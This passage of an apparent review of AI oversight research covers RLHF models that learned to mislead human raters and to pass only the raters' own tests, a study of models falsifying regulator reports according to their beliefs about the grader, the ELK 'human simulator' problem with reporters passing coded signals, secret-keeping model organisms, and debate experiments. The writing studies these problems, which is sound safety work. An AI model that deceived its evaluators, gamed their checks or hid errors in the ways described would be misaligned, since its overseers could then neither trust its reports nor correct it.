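With only the first four blocks, the vulnerability column contains only zeros, so the ratings carry no information about vulnerabilities, and an algorithm could conclude that the reviewer likes them. Block 5, where the reviewer does notice a vulnerability, provides that information. Suppose the reviewer rates block 4 at 2 and block 5 at −8. The only perceived difference is the vulnerability, so it must be worth −10. Block 4 also contains a vulnerability, which the reviewer missed, so its true value is −8 as well. The algorithm can infer this without the reviewer learning of the mistake. An algorithm that assumed the reviewer had seen both vulnerabilities would have two contradictory ratings for the same features.

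The method requires a great deal of knowledge about the person:

- which features the person cares about
- how strongly each feature is present in any complete run
- how strongly the person believed each feature was present in what they saw

It also requires the person to notice each kind of problem that matters at least some of the time. If no reviewer ever recognizes a certain type of vulnerability, no model of the reviewers' beliefs can recover what they would have thought of it.

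Lang and Forré show that a different set of features can stand in for the rater's own if the rater's features can be calculated from it as weighted sums, both for what happened and for what the rater believed. They suggest taking a larger set of features from the internal activations of a capable language model. One copy of the model would process the complete run, to represent what happened, and another would process what the rater saw, to represent what the rater believed. A simple formula fitted to the ratings and the second copy's activations would then predict returns from the first copy's activations.

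If the rater lacks only access to the full run, the two copies can be identical. It is then simple to adapt ordinary RLHF by training the reward model on the log the rater read instead of the full run. If the rater also lacks competence, the second copy must share the rater's blind spots. Lang and Forré consider telling it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, since a model told to imitate a person might change its answers without changing its internal activations. They did not test the proposal, and it would leave the evaluator relying on a model's representation of events that the evaluator can't check. Lang and colleagues also mention letting the rater ask the AI what is missing, which raises the problem of whether the AI would answer from its own knowledge.

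### Experiments with people

The simulated raters were designed to behave as the theory assumes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real people, who judged answers from small language models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model generated an answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, along with a supporting argument, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to test it. The raters could consult the whole passage or program but had little time to do so.

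After RLHF, people approved of the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
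| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters were no less careful with the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. For the programs, the reward was based on a few easy tests, like those raters usually ran, and the model learned to pass the tests people tended to write. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first one the rater tried. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the rater wrote, and its code was harder to read.

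Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now old. The study also did not vary the time limit, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if raters had an hour.

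More recent evidence suggests stronger models can adapt to what they believe about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of OpenAI's o3 models from early and late in reinforcement learning. Some copies believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and others believed the reverse. In one test, a model would face negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The early version falsified reports about equally often under either belief, but the late version's behavior differed greatly between the two. In the CUDA example, the agent drifts toward hiding errors because hiding them earns more reward. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader might hide errors in a new task before anyone has rewarded it for doing so. The experiment did not involve human raters.

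### Ratings after the outcome

Another approach is to ask for the rating later, when the rater knows more. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that help customers choose products. The chatbot has a table of each product's features, and the customer learns about them only by asking. A customer who rates the conversation right away is rating a prediction about the purchase, which the chatbot can influence. With ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had it, though none did.

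In *hindsight feedback*, the customer decides what to buy, a second AI model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees the outcome before giving a rating. For training, Liang and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, both as the customer who gave the ratings and as the simulator. They then recruited 200 people to shop with the trained chatbots. The participants received requirements such as "must have 8K resolution", asked questions, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

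| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

(A purchase that fails the requirement has a value of −1, and buying nothing has a value of 0. A suitable purchase is worth up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable product. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.)

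The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a customer's first rating and the value of the decision for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but they did find one for the other chatbot, which suggests that its customers had a more accurate picture of what they were buying. Participants shopped for assigned requirements with prewritten chatbot replies, and a language model supplied the training feedback, so the study shows how people respond to the trained chatbots but not how well people's own hindsight ratings would train them.

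The simulator does not have to be perfect. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors are harmless in one respect. It does not see what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by making the outcome sound better. But a simulator that always overlooks a certain kind of harm will still lead raters to approve of that harm. The outcome also has to reveal the missing fact. Customers who bought nothing received no new information, so a customer wrongly talked out of a good product would not have found out.

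In the shopping study, the researchers had the true features of every product. For the CUDA installation, a simulator given the fact that CUDA was missing could show the user's next program crashing, and the rater would mark the agent down for the hidden failure. A simulator given only the log could not reliably predict whether the program would run, and it would have no basis for predicting a different result when the agent hid a failure than when it simply stopped.

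## Asking a model what the cameras do not show

A rater who reads an incomplete log cannot tell whether CUDA is missing. The agent that tried to install it may well know, so the rater could ask, but it is hard to get an answer based on what the agent knows when nobody can check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, described this problem, which is now known by the report's title, often shortened to ELK.

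### A diamond in a vault

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. The building has cameras and many devices for stopping thieves. The devices are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that will follow. As in RLHF, a reward model learns from people's ratings, in this case ratings of predicted videos. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video the reward model rates highly.

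The search may find actions that keep the diamond safe, but it may also find actions that replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, and the predicted video will look just as good. Yet a predictor that correctly predicts the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it must in some sense contain information that something is wrong with the picture. More cameras would help only until the system found a plan that made the footage from all of them look right. Christiano and colleagues would also rather not depend on adding sensors faster than their own security system can get around them.

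They suggest adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The activation oracles described earlier are a practical attempt at something similar. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, for example because a weak AI system is operating the vault and any tampering is obvious. They can only hope that the reporter will also answer correctly when the tampering is not obvious.

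Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. In the example below, the first three cases are in the training data and the fourth occurs later.

| Case | What the video shows | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
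|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and holds a photograph of it up to the camera | A hand holding a photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera an old recording | The diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

Both reporters answer all three training cases correctly, so training error does not favor either one. Ten thousand more cases of the same kinds would not change this. Labeling mistakes make matters worse by favoring the human simulator. If the fourth case slipped into the training data and a person labeled it "yes", the human simulator would match all four labels and the direct translator only three.

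The difference matters because the system uses the answers to choose plans. If it rejects every plan for which the reporter answers "no", a direct translator will eliminate the plans that involve tampering. A human simulator will eliminate only the plans whose tampering a person would have noticed anyway, so the search will again favor plans that deceive the owner.

### Proposals and counterexamples

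Christiano and colleagues conduct their research as a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other looks for a plausible situation in which the method would produce the human simulator. One such situation, even an unlikely one, defeats the proposal. They set this standard because they worry that a method that works on today's systems could fail with little warning on more capable ones. A counterexample therefore shows that a method is not guaranteed to work, but it does not show how often the method would fail.

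An obvious proposal is to include some correctly labeled cases of hidden tampering in the training data, but this does not rule out every reporter that simulates a human observer. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws a person could think of, and a trusted operator exploits one of them and records what really happened. People who only watch the video will probably miss it, so a reporter that copies them will get the case wrong. A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred flaws, will get it right, but it will still answer wrongly if the AI system finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

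In the first two months after the report came out, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, awards totaling $274,000, and counterexamples to each main type of proposal.

Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, not just with the video. If two situations produce identical videos but the diamond is safe in only one, the human simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that settles a random choice. Suppose a person who watched the video would put the probability of a theft at 5%. The reporter could take two digits from somewhere in the state and say the diamond was gone whenever they were 95 or higher. Its answers would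 vary with the state and match the person's beliefs on average, but they would not depend on whether the diamond was safe.

Random answers might be of little use, so other contestants proposed giving the reporter's answers to a second AI system and rewarding the reporter if they helped that system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A reporter could then pass on information in code, hidden in its choice of words or, if the wording were fixed, in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could drop such clearly irrelevant questions, but they cannot stop asking whether someone has tampered with the camera, and a reporter could use that answer for signaling too. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to the proposals that blocked the simpler codes, because it was far from certain that a reporter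 could manage the more difficult ones.

Another prize went to a proposal based on gradual change. A thief raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer no longer sees it move. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator switches from "no" to "yes". Training could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. This fails if the predictor stores information as something like sentences. Adding "not" is a small change to a sentence but can make it describe a very different situation in the vault, so the direct translator's answers would also change abruptly.

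### What the 2026 theorem proves

These counterexamples concern particular methods. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about a whole class of methods.

The first example is a weather reporter, an AI system that answers questions using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have the same measurements, so they can reward a correct answer about the temperature. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so it is a *latent variable*, one that a given party cannot observe directly. The sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI system may be able to infer it, but the developers cannot compare its answer with the truth.

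The evaluator cannot observe the sunshine because they lack access to it, but a lack of competence can have much the same effect. For example, a person may receive data from a drone's laser scanner but be unable to work out an object's shape from it, while the AI system flying the drone can.

Write Y for the true value of the variable, D for the AI system's answer, and *x* for what the system observes. Friedl and colleagues separate two standards for the answer:

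- It is *truthful* if D = Y.
- It is *honest* if D is the value that the system itself considers most likely, the *y* with the highest P_A(Y = *y* | *x*). The subscript A marks probabilities in the system's own model of the world.

A football referee who relies on linesmen will sometimes make a wrong call while honestly reporting his best guess, even if the linesmen are right 99% of the time. Friedl and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, honesty and truth coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train an honest system.

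But the rewards come from an evaluator, who may be wrong. Let E be the answer the evaluator believes. The system earns 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. A system that always aims to match E is an *evaluation simulator*. This is the same as the human simulator, except that the evaluator doesn't have to be human.

Theorem 5.1 applies when the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Suppose the system is 90% sure that the diamond is gone and 80% sure that the evaluator believes it is still there. The honest answer, that it is gone, has only a 20% chance of being rewarded, while the dishonest answer has an 80% chance, so every system that maximizes its reward will give the dishonest answer. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the evaluator is right about the vault but presses the wrong button one time in ten, the honest answer still has the best chance of being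 rewarded.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in another situation. If the training method is indifferent between systems that do equally well in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof compares two goals:

1. The first goal, U, gives 1 for the most likely value of Y. The second, Ũ, gives 1 for matching E.
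2. The evaluator is always right during training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. Take a system that pursues Ũ in every situation. By step 2, it also gets the highest possible score on U during training.
4. An indifferent training method may produce any system with the highest score, including this one.
5. In a situation where the evaluator is wrong, the two goals call for different answers, and this system gives the evaluator's.

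This is the argument from the table about the vault, with any set of training situations in place of the first three rows.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It shows that the training method cannot guarantee an honest system. An honest system also gets the highest score in training, so the method may still produce one, but the proof does not show which outcome is more likely.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks learn simpler functions first, so real training is not indifferent between systems that score equally well. Nobody knows whether this bias favors the direct translator. Developers can also make training favor systems for how they compute their answers, not only for what they answer. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing reporters for using a lot of computation. The predictor has already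 worked out where the diamond is, so a direct translator may only have to look up the result, while a human simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues point out that the penalty would fail if imitating a person's reasoning took little computation, but they found this approach more hopeful than the ones they had examined earlier.

In another respect the theorem makes the problem too easy. It assumes that the system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so that a question about the diamond refers to something in the system's own model. Christiano and colleagues regard a possible mismatch of concepts as a core part of the problem. If a predictor represents only what is at each position in the room, the translator is still simple, because it just has to check the positions for a diamond. But a predictor might use concepts that have no short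 explanation in human language. A direct translator could then be far more complicated than a human simulator, and training that prefers simple functions would wrongly favor the simulator.

### Experiments with known secrets

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models that know something the researchers also know. Two early examples date from 2023. Friedl and colleagues mention benchmarks by Roger and others for detecting *measurement tampering*, in which a system makes the measurements look good without achieving what they are meant to measure. Mallen and others trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), the team then applied linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the activations. Probes on the middle layers often found the knowledge regardless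 of the model's eventual answer.

More recent models also deny what they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model. The first gives hints about a secret word, as in the tests of activation oracles. The second follows encoded instructions, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing them. The third denies knowing the user's gender but gives advice suited to a woman or, in another version, to a man. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret.

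The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. A variant had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. With these, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but much less often on the secret word. The auditor always knew what kind of secret to look for, and could have gotten the gender right half the time by chance.

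Reading the model's activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment. In an earlier draft, these methods appeared to work much better on the secret word. The training data contained few ordinary conversations, which biased the model's activations toward its secret all the time. The effect disappeared when the researchers added unrelated chats. A method that works on a model with an artificial secret may therefore be detecting traces of the training that put the secret there.

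Asking a human simulator to finish a sentence is also unlikely to work. The secret-keepers can state their secrets but learned in training not to do so in certain kinds of replies, whereas a human simulator has learned to answer every question about the vault with what a person would believe. If given "The diamond is really" to complete, it would probably add "on the pedestal".

Elicitation can also fail on models that are better at keeping secrets. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) reports that other researchers recovered almost all the hidden ability of some earlier test models with the help of a weaker model, but that most elicitation methods failed on the harder test model built for the paper.

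### Methods that need no correct answers

The vault's owner has no correct answers for the cases that matter, so some researchers look for signs of truth that can be found without those answers. One method makes two copies of a claim, adds "Yes" to one and "No" to the other, and searches the model's activations for a direction along which the two copies always get confident and opposite scores. Truth has this pattern, since a claim and its denial cannot both be true. But any other yes-or-no property has it too, including whether a particular person would agree with the claim.

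Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this method and several others on data with one of three realistic difficulties: a feature more prominent than truth, training examples nearly all of one kind, or some questions with no definite answer. No method was reliable on any of the three. When the task was to sort political statements by accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Combining methods helped only partly. The experiments used two versions of Llama 3.1, now an old model, but it is not clear that a more capable model would have fewer prominent features that compete with truth.

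Even a method that finds the right direction does not show which end of it means "true". The same ambiguity arises in a translation that swaps "left" and "right" everywhere. Canavan and colleagues chose the end that scored better, but they needed the correct answers to calculate the score.

Harris and colleagues instead tell the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, and afterward tell it that the evaluator is excellent. In their clearest test, a small model had to judge whether a user had added two numbers correctly. Rejecting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1. Accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, which the prompt stated. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level that had never occurred in training. The model then judged 73.8% of the sums correctly, compared with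 51.5% for a model trained without being told the evaluator's suggestibility. The results varied a lot, and three of the nine training runs failed.

The test is easier than the vault because the model had already practiced being honest with the stricter evaluators. Whenever accepting a wrong sum earned a reward of less than 1, rejecting it earned more. The researchers also needed to know the correct sums to set the rewards. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in the contest, with training data from a series of numbered evaluators, each more careful than the last. A model could learn how the answers change with the number, but it would have no particular reason to tell the truth when given a number higher than any real evaluator could have.

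### From known secrets to unknown facts

Success on known secrets is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used their knowledge of the answers. Cywiński and colleagues chose the wording of their prompts using separate examples whose secrets they knew, and Canavan and colleagues chose the network layer where their probes worked best on ordinary mathematics problems. This is normal practice, and both groups tested their methods on new examples, but all the secrets were facts that people understood.

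The reasoning behind Theorem 5.2 also applies to choosing a method. Suppose researchers compare many methods and keep the one that recovers the most known secrets. One method might report what the model knows, and another might report what a well-informed researcher would believe. The well-informed researcher is always right in these tests, so both methods would get a perfect score no matter how many secrets were included.

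More realistic tests would remove some of the doubt. Finke and colleagues describe work by Casademunt and others on censored language models, which withhold knowledge they acquired in training without researchers planting it. This avoids artificial traces, though people can still look up the facts. Contestants also suggested training the reporter in detailed simulations, where the correct answer to every question is available. The Alignment Research Center replied that sufficiently realistic simulations are too hard to build, and that a reporter could be a direct translator in the simulation but not in the real world.

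The prospects are better for facts that someone could check with extra effort. Suppose the owner opens the vault after one plan in a hundred and records whether the diamond is there. Some cases where the video is misleading will enter the training data with the correct label, and a reporter that imitates people watching the video will get them wrong. A reporter could still learn to predict what the owner would find in the vault. Its answers would differ from the direct translator's only when the thief had left a fake good enough to pass the inspection.

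## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The vault's owner wanted a reporter that answers honestly. Economists have long studied how much a listener can learn from an adviser with interests of their own, when the listener knows what those interests are. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, answered this for *cheap talk*, meaning messages that nobody can check and whose sending does not itself affect anyone's payoff.

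Suppose a garage inspects a car and finds out how much the owner should spend on repairs. The right amount, *t*, is between $0 and $1,000, and as far as the owner knows, every amount in that range is equally likely. The owner wants to spend exactly *t*, but the garage wants the owner to spend $100 more. If the owner spends *a*, the owner's loss is (*a* − *t*)² and the garage's loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)², where all amounts are in thousands of dollars and the bias *b* is 0.1.

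Exact figures are useless here. If the owner believed them, a garage that found $500 of necessary work would say $600, and if the owner learned to subtract $100, it would say $700. Vaguer messages can work better. Suppose the garage says "minor" when the right amount is below $300 and "major" when it is above. The owner then spends the middle of the indicated range, $150 or $650. When the right amount is exactly $300, the garage wants the owner to spend $400, which is equally far from both. Below $300 the garage prefers the result of saying "minor", and above $300 it prefers the result of saying "major", so it has no reason to lie.

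For a split at *x*, the owner spends *x*/2 or (1 + *x*)/2, and the garage's preferred amount at the split has to be halfway between them:

*x* + *b* = (1 + 2*x*)/4, so *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*

The split is at 0.3 when the bias is 0.1. It falls to 0 when the bias is 0.25, so "major" covers every case and the owner learns nothing. Dean (2017) derives the general condition in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*: *N* different messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1. With a bias of 0.1 and three messages, the left side is 1.2, so the garage can use at most two messages. Two messages reduce the owner's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. But the owner could also ignore the garage, and then the garage would have no reason to choose its words carefully.

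An AI system assigned an answer to defend argues for the same verdict whether or not that answer is correct, so its unsupported assertions are as uninformative as reports from a garage that tells every customer their brake pads are worn.

### Evidence and a rival

Suppose the garage has a certified measurement that it can show or withhold but not alter. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the study of such verifiable information as one of two main approaches to strategic communication, with cheap talk as the other. If the garage now wants the owner to spend as much as possible, it will show the measurement when the car needs $1,000 of work. An owner who sees no measurement can then rule out $1,000, so a garage that measured $990 is also better off showing it. The same reasoning applies to each lower amount, so an owner who sees no measurement can conclude that the car needs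 no work.

The owner has to know that the measurement exists and what the garage wants. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a listener with this kind of knowledge and shrewdness may not need a second adviser. For other listeners, competition between advisers is not enough in general, but it can reduce or even eliminate the need for knowledge and shrewdness if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. A rival garage that wants the owner to spend nothing will show any favorable measurement the first garage left out, so the owner doesn't have to know which measurements exist.

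### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems that people cannot supervise unaided. Testing it requires judges who cannot answer the questions alone, and the simplest approach is to hide information from the judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that this leaves their ability to reason intact. These experiments therefore test debate with judges who lack information rather than ability.

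Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science fiction stories of about 27,700 characters. They chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that readers with unlimited time got right. Each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge, who had not read the story, read the question and both answers and gave each answer a probability.
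2. Two debaters, who had read the story, each wrote an opening statement for their assigned answer without seeing the other's.
3. The judge asked questions or made comments, and updated the probabilities.
4. Debater A replied, and then debater B.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeated until the judge ended the debate. The judge's final probabilities were the verdict.

A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word.

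Each debater's score was log₂ of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*n*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *n* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. A judge who was 90% sure lost 0.15 points if right and 3.3 if wrong, so overstating confidence was a bad strategy. The small penalty for continuing kept judges from drawing out the debate until they had seen most of the story.

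In *consultancy*, the judge talks to a single consultant, who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The consultant had twice a debater's character limits, so the judge could see as much text per round as in a debate. Michael and his co-authors designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater faces one persuasive system and cannot tell when it is wrong.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

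Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, who took turns debating and judging. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. They ran 413 sessions, including 154 debates between people.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models do all the arguing. Debates lasted three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time. Software searched the story for each quotation and marked it as verified or unverified, and judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Language models also served as judges.

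| Who argued and who judged | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (2023) | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (2023) | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued, people judged (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued, a language model judged (2024) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The 60% comes from a separate test with different questions, so it is only a rough baseline. In earlier work, people who could read the story answered about 89% of such questions correctly, so the judges of the 2024 debates did nearly as well without it. The 2023 result is weaker because the difference between 84% and 74% was only just statistically significant, and because the researchers added consultancy months after the debates had begun, with a somewhat different group of debaters. Human debates were the only sessions in which judges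 scored better on average (−0.89) than they would have by giving each answer 50% and stopping immediately (−1).

Debate had no advantage over consultancy in 2023 when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants. When it defended the right answer, judges were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared.

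If better advocates make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable, debate should become more useful as AI systems improve. Khan and his co-authors tested this by having models write several versions of each argument, sometimes as many as 32, and having another model that had not seen the story pick the most persuasive. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more.

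This is good evidence that a rival matters, but the liars may have been unusually weak. Developers had trained these models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues noticed that they often conceded when defending a wrong answer. The team reduced the problem by choosing more plausible wrong answers and adjusting the instructions. Michael and his co-authors also warn that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

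Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested a wider range of tasks, using only language models as judges. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks, three of which included an article that the judge could not see. On those three, every judge except the weakest, Gemma7B, did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. Gemma7B did no better with debate than with no help. Every judge did best when it could read the article.

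One of these tasks was unusually favorable to the debater defending the correct answer. The hidden text was an expert's explanation of that answer, so the other debater had to support the wrong answer with quotations from that explanation.

In the experiments so far, a consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, which is more often than a capable system would choose to. Kenton and his co-authors therefore also let the AI system defend the answer it believed. When the article was hidden from the judge, the system chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right just as often. Judges were more accurate overall with this kind of consultant than with a debate in which one side chose its answer. But when the system chose wrongly, they were much more likely to notice in a debate. Catching these mistakes matters more for training than overall accuracy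 does, because a judge who approves of them will reinforce them.

### Where the judges went wrong

Both groups that used human judges read through the sessions with wrong verdicts and recorded the causes. One verdict could have several.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates, 2023 | Consultancies, 2023 | Debates, 2024 | Consultancies, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |
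| Honest side made poor use of the evidence | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge overlooked or misread something | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Text only implied the correct answer | 4% | 8% | 14% | 4% |

(The 2023 columns cover people arguing with people, and each is based on only about 25 mistakes.)

The most common mistake in consultancy is the one that the theory of verifiable evidence predicts a poorly informed listener will make. A dishonest consultant quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and left out the ones that contradicted it. When a judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, the judge couldn't tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it. An owner who knows that the garage has exactly one measurement can draw a conclusion when the garage doesn't report it, but a judge who has not read the story doesn't know what evidence the consultant could have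 quoted.

In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and has a strong reason to quote the missing passage. Most of the remaining mistakes happened because the honest debater did not quote it or the judge did not pay enough attention. Better debaters could reduce the first kind of mistake. Impatience explains some of the judges' inattention. In a third of the 2023 debates that ended in a mistake, the judge stopped after one round or right after switching sides, before the other debater could respond.

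In the later experiments, however, Khan and colleagues found that a third round did not make language-model judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Neither side could answer the other in the first round of these debates, so later rounds should have helped if the main benefit of debate came from exposing flaws in the other side's argument.

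### More recent experiments

Researchers have continued to use hidden stories, mostly to study how to produce better debaters. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved debating strategies in the same setup, where both debaters read the story and the judge sees only the transcript. It found that selecting strategies for persuasiveness improved generalization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews a 2024 experiment in which a model trained by debating copies of itself, with a judge's preferences as the reward. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4%. This gain was modest, but it came from training, whereas the three experiments described above mostly tested how existing models argued when prompted.

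Other recent work hides no text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer, and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave their debaters no privileged text. Those experiments study a gap in ability, so the results with hidden stories do not necessarily apply to them.

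### What a verified quotation contributes

The judges in these experiments could see some of the story through quotations, which revealed an average of 3.5% of it in human debates. When Khan and his co-authors surveyed their judges partway through the project, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

A debater can claim that the captain survived whether or not he did, but can produce a verified quotation only if the story contains it. In Bayes' rule, P(*m* | *s*) is zero for every story without the quoted sentence, so the judge can rule out those stories without trusting the debater.

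But the check only compares words, so a debater can still mislead with accurate quotations. "The captain was dead" would pass if the story said "Everyone believed that the captain was dead". In a debate, the opponent can quote the whole sentence, but in a consultancy the judge would have to suspect that something was missing and persuade the consultant to show it.

Khan and his co-authors tested how much the quotations contributed by removing either the quotations or the arguments. With only arguments, the language-model judge was less accurate in both debate and consultancy, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. With only quotations, it was more accurate than with both, apparently because the arguments helped the debaters with the wrong answer more than they helped the judge. Kenton and his co-authors conclude that checking quotations may have contributed more to the judge's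 accuracy than the debating did, and that a tool for checking them may be unrealistic when people supervise much more capable systems.

Khan and his co-authors acknowledge that without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could make up another story in which the wrong answer is right. The judge would then have two consistent accounts and no way to choose between them, like the evaluator whose screen looks the same after a successful repair and a failed one. Even with the tool for verifying quotations, some language-model judges believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

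Some facts also have no short passage that establishes them. In the 2024 experiment, 26% of the mistaken debates involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A language model's general knowledge is even harder to demonstrate, since the model may be unable to point to any source for it. In the vault, if a thief had fed the camera an old recording, two AI systems could debate whether the diamond was still there, and every accurate quotation from the video would support the wrong answer.

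### Tasks with something to quote

Khan and his co-authors reply that useful debates will rest on evidence that someone can verify, which differs by field. A debate about physics could use experimental data, and a debate about a scientific question could quote published papers. Much of the work people now give AI agents also leaves files, logs and test results, and a judge can check one line of a log without understanding the rest. If debate works because of quotations, it should work best on tasks like these.

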